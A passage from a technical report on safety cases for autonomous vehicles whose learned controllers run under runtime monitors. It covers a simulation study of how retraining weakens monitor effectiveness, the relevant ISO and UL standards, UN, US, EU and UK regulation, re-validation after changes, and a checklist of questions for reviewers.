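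Each version drove in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four traffic levels and four random seeds. It first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the drive with the monitor, which could brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. They set this limit because an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. As a result, the monitor could only prevent crashes in this experiment, not cause them.

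The table shows the results with twice the usual number of vehicles on the road.

| Controller version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Version 5 was the safest version without the monitor, but version 2 was safer than version 5 when both had it, because the monitor could catch most of version 2's errors. Averaged over all four levels of traffic, version 5 had 31% fewer crashes than version 2 without the monitor and 13% more with it. An engineer who measured the percentage by which the monitor reduced version 2's crash rate, and assumed the same reduction for version 5, would have underestimated version 5's crash rate with the monitor by 39%.

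Without the monitor, these cars crashed every one to three kilometres, and all five versions came from one training run. Terrosi and colleagues offer the figures only as proof that the effect can occur and don't estimate how common it is. The monitor was less effective with version 5 than with version 2 at every level of traffic, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The reversal in overall safety is less certain, because in normal traffic the two versions had almost equal crash rates with the monitor on, at 0.120 and 0.125 crashes per km.

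They conclude that developers have to reassess the controller and monitor together after every change to the learned part, which is much more work than testing each one separately. Later work by Salako and Muhammad, which this report covers under statistical methods, examines how records of a monitor's failures should affect an assessor's confidence. Repeating the experiment with a well-trained controller would be the most useful next step, but the later work doesn't do this.

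The result is consistent with the Simplex guarantee, which holds for any main controller but requires a proven switching test. The monitor in CARLA had no such proof. Even with a proven test, a retrained controller may drive closer to the limits or make most of its remaining errors in glare, and the developer's estimate for cases outside the assumptions would then be out of date.

### Where the evidence fits in the standards

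Four standards cover most of this ground. They overlap, and a developer would normally use them together.

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems, whether from a hardware fault or a software bug. It grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Designers may divide a strict requirement between two components, such as a controller and a monitor, but only if they show that the two are sufficiently independent. The independence analysis should include glare that could make both components fail. For software units at levels C and D, the standard recommends formal verification but does not require it.

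A network can also cause a crash while running as programmed, for instance by misjudging a gap in fog. ISO 21448 covers such cases. Its users look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, then have to argue that the risk from known and unknown conditions is low enough. Perception error bounds, failure-rate estimates and searches for rare crashes can support this work. A register of assumptions can too, since each entry describes a condition under which the car may no longer be safe.

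ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles, including the data used to train and test them. It is a "publicly available specification", which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. The specification calls for an assurance argument, and a proof about the network, together with a record of which version it applies to, is natural evidence for that argument.

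UL 4600 covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It specifies what the argument must address and leaves the design and test methods to the developer. It also calls for measurements in service that show whether the claims remain true, which gives monitor alarms a formal place in the argument.

Rueß and Burton argue that traditional safety engineering doesn't suit learned systems, because it depends on having a human who can take over, predictable behaviour, a well-defined setting and a complete specification. Their argument fits a camera network, but it applies much less to a monitor that evaluates one formula, because the monitor's behaviour is predictable and its specification fits on a page. A developer who keeps the monitor and backup simple can therefore use the older standard where it works best.

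### What regulators require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two UN texts on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The texts have different legal effects.

The first is UN Regulation 185, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in October 2026. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries that the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest possible adoption date is the end of January 2027.

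The second is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country should then begin its own process for adopting all or part of the text. A country that decides it can't do so has to give its reasons in writing.

According to NHTSA, the draft includes requirements for driving performance, a safety management system at the manufacturer, the manufacturer's testing, a valid safety case and monitoring after deployment. Both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A summary of the second text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing as kinds of validation.

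None of these descriptions requires formal proof or gives it special credit. A developer could include a proof in the safety case in addition to the tests, but not in place of them. The authority assessing the case would then decide how much weight to give the proof. Guidance on evidence was still in draft in mid-2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs lists safety-case provisions and end-to-end driving systems on the agenda for a working-group session in The Hague in December 2026.

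The EU incorporates regulations made under the 1958 agreement into its own approval system (European Commission, 2025), and it has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. In a working draft of such rules, the European Commission (2021) asked manufacturers to describe their methods, how they had validated their tools, and the uncertainty of the results. The draft is not the law in force, but those headings would suit a proof well, because the verifier is a tool that needs validation and the proof's assumptions are a large part of the uncertainty.

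In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, but it does not prescribe proof as the way to show this. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

As of mid-2026, the United States had no general federal requirement for driverless cars to have a safety case. Covington reports that NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme, on 26 June. It also reports that the UN text has no legal force in the United States unless NHTSA makes a rule. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was working on requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

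A June proposal from NHTSA would remove the requirement for hand or foot brake controls in cars that no human will ever drive, while keeping the same stopping-distance tests. NHTSA treats whether the car brakes at the right moment as a separate question. In the two-car argument, the stopping-distance tests give evidence for the guaranteed braking rate b, but the rule doesn't cover the controller or the monitor.

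Congress may go further for lorries. Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) describes a bill that a House committee approved in May by 62 votes to 2, though despite the title, the full House has not yet passed it. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard under which manufacturers would use a safety case to show that a driverless lorry is at least as safe as a human-driven one. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* adds that manufacturers would certify their own systems. The safety case would cover hardware, software, the operational design domain, a hazard analysis and cybersecurity.

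### What developers disclose

Several developers say they put a separate check around their learned driving software. One example is Waymo's learned system for checking trajectories, mentioned in the first section. Mobileye presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a set of limits on what the planner may do. NVIDIA announced a comparable layer, Safety Force Field, in 2019 and described it as a supervisor that can veto and correct the main planner's choices.

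Outsiders can check part of the safety argument. Mobileye published its safe-distance formula, which let other researchers check it with a theorem prover. But checking the formula doesn't establish which braking rates a production car uses, how accurately it measures the gap, or whether its software implements the formula correctly. A learned checker has no such formula for outsiders to examine.

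US developers have to report crashes to NHTSA, and the agency can follow up, as it did with Avride after reviewing both reports and footage. These reports help show how safe the complete car is, but not how well the checking layer works, because they mostly contain errors that got past it. Calculating the share of errors it misses also requires the number it caught, which only the developer has.

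An outside assessor with access to the developer's recordings could estimate that number by simulating how each drive would have continued if the checker had not intervened, though the estimate would depend partly on the simulator. Guan and colleagues list runtime safety assurance among the open problems of end-to-end driving, so it would be unwise to assume that companies have privately solved it.

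### After a change

A safety case applies to one version of the car in one setting. The table shows what a developer has to redo for the two-car argument after some common changes.

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained driving network | The proof about the network, failure rates for the whole car, and the share of errors the monitor catches | The proofs of the monitor formula and backup |
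| New camera or perception software | Error bounds, and confidence estimates based on the old sensor | All proofs, if the new errors stay within the limits they allow |
| Different brakes, tyres or load | The guaranteed braking rate, and any network check that used its value | The following-distance proof, with the new value inserted |
| New roads or climate | The frequencies of encounters and failed assumptions | The proofs, wherever their assumptions still hold |
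| New computer or number format | Timing tests and the allowance for rounding | The proof about the vehicle model |

The proof of the following-distance condition is the easiest to reuse because it uses symbols for the braking rates and the reaction time. Engineers can insert new values without redoing the proof, as long as b does not exceed B. A network check uses specific numbers, so they have to rerun it, but for a network with three inputs this may take only hours. The statistical evidence is the hardest to replace because it needs new runs or new driving.

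Developers can reduce this work by including a margin in the original claims. If the perception software has a gap error of 0.6 m and the proof allows 1 m, switching to a slightly worse camera requires only a new calibration. However, the margin makes the vehicle keep a longer following distance even before the camera changes.

Engineers can use monitor alarms to check the estimated frequencies of failed assumptions. The argument above allowed for a failed assumption in one in 10,000 encounters, or about 5 in 50,000. If the monitors record 15 confirmed failures in 50,000 encounters, the estimate is almost certainly too low, because the chance of 15 or more at the claimed rate is less than one in 4,000. The developer should then restrict where the car drives or repair the cause rather than wait for a crash. A low count is weaker evidence, because the monitors may have missed some failures.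 Engineers can estimate how many by closely examining a random sample of drives without alarms.

Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training the network on the situations that raised alarms would make the monitor less effective. A simple calculation suggests that it could. Suppose the controller makes 100 dangerous errors per million demands, and the monitor catches 90. Retraining on the recorded alarms removes 80 of those 90 and none of the 10 the monitor missed. The controller now makes only 20 errors, but the monitor's success rate has fallen from 90% to 50%. Ten errors still get past it, so the car is as dangerous as before. If the safety case still used 90%, it would predict two undetected errors instead of ten.

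Phan and colleagues' rover also learned from its interventions, but its switching test had a safety argument that covered every command. A developer without such a test should also look for errors that triggered no intervention, for example by reviewing near misses and searching for failures in simulation, and train on them.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer rarely has time to check every proof and test, but should be able to use these questions to find most of the weak points in a safety case like the one for the two cars.

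| Question | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the car claimed to do, and from which starting states? | "Verified safe", with no speeds, distances or time limit |
| Is the verified network the one in the car? | The proof covers an earlier training run, or the network before rounding |
| What supports the vehicle model? | Simulations that use the same equations as the proof |
| How often does each assumption fail? | A list of assumptions without frequencies, or frequencies from another region |
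| What happens when one does fail? | "The backup takes over", although the backup needs the same assumption |
| What share of the controller's own errors does the monitor miss? | Two separately measured failure rates multiplied together |
| What do the controller, monitor and backup have in common? | Different programming teams, but the same camera |
| Does every alarm leave enough time to respond? | An average computing time, or a count of alarms without their timing |
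| Where did the test encounters come from? | Engineers chose them by hand, or kept testing until the result looked good |
| What happens after the backup has stopped the car? | The analysis ends at standstill, with no mention of traffic behind |
| What has changed since the evidence was collected? | "Only a minor update", with no list of the results it affects |
| Which observation on the road would make you withdraw the claim? | No threshold, or nobody with the authority to act on it |
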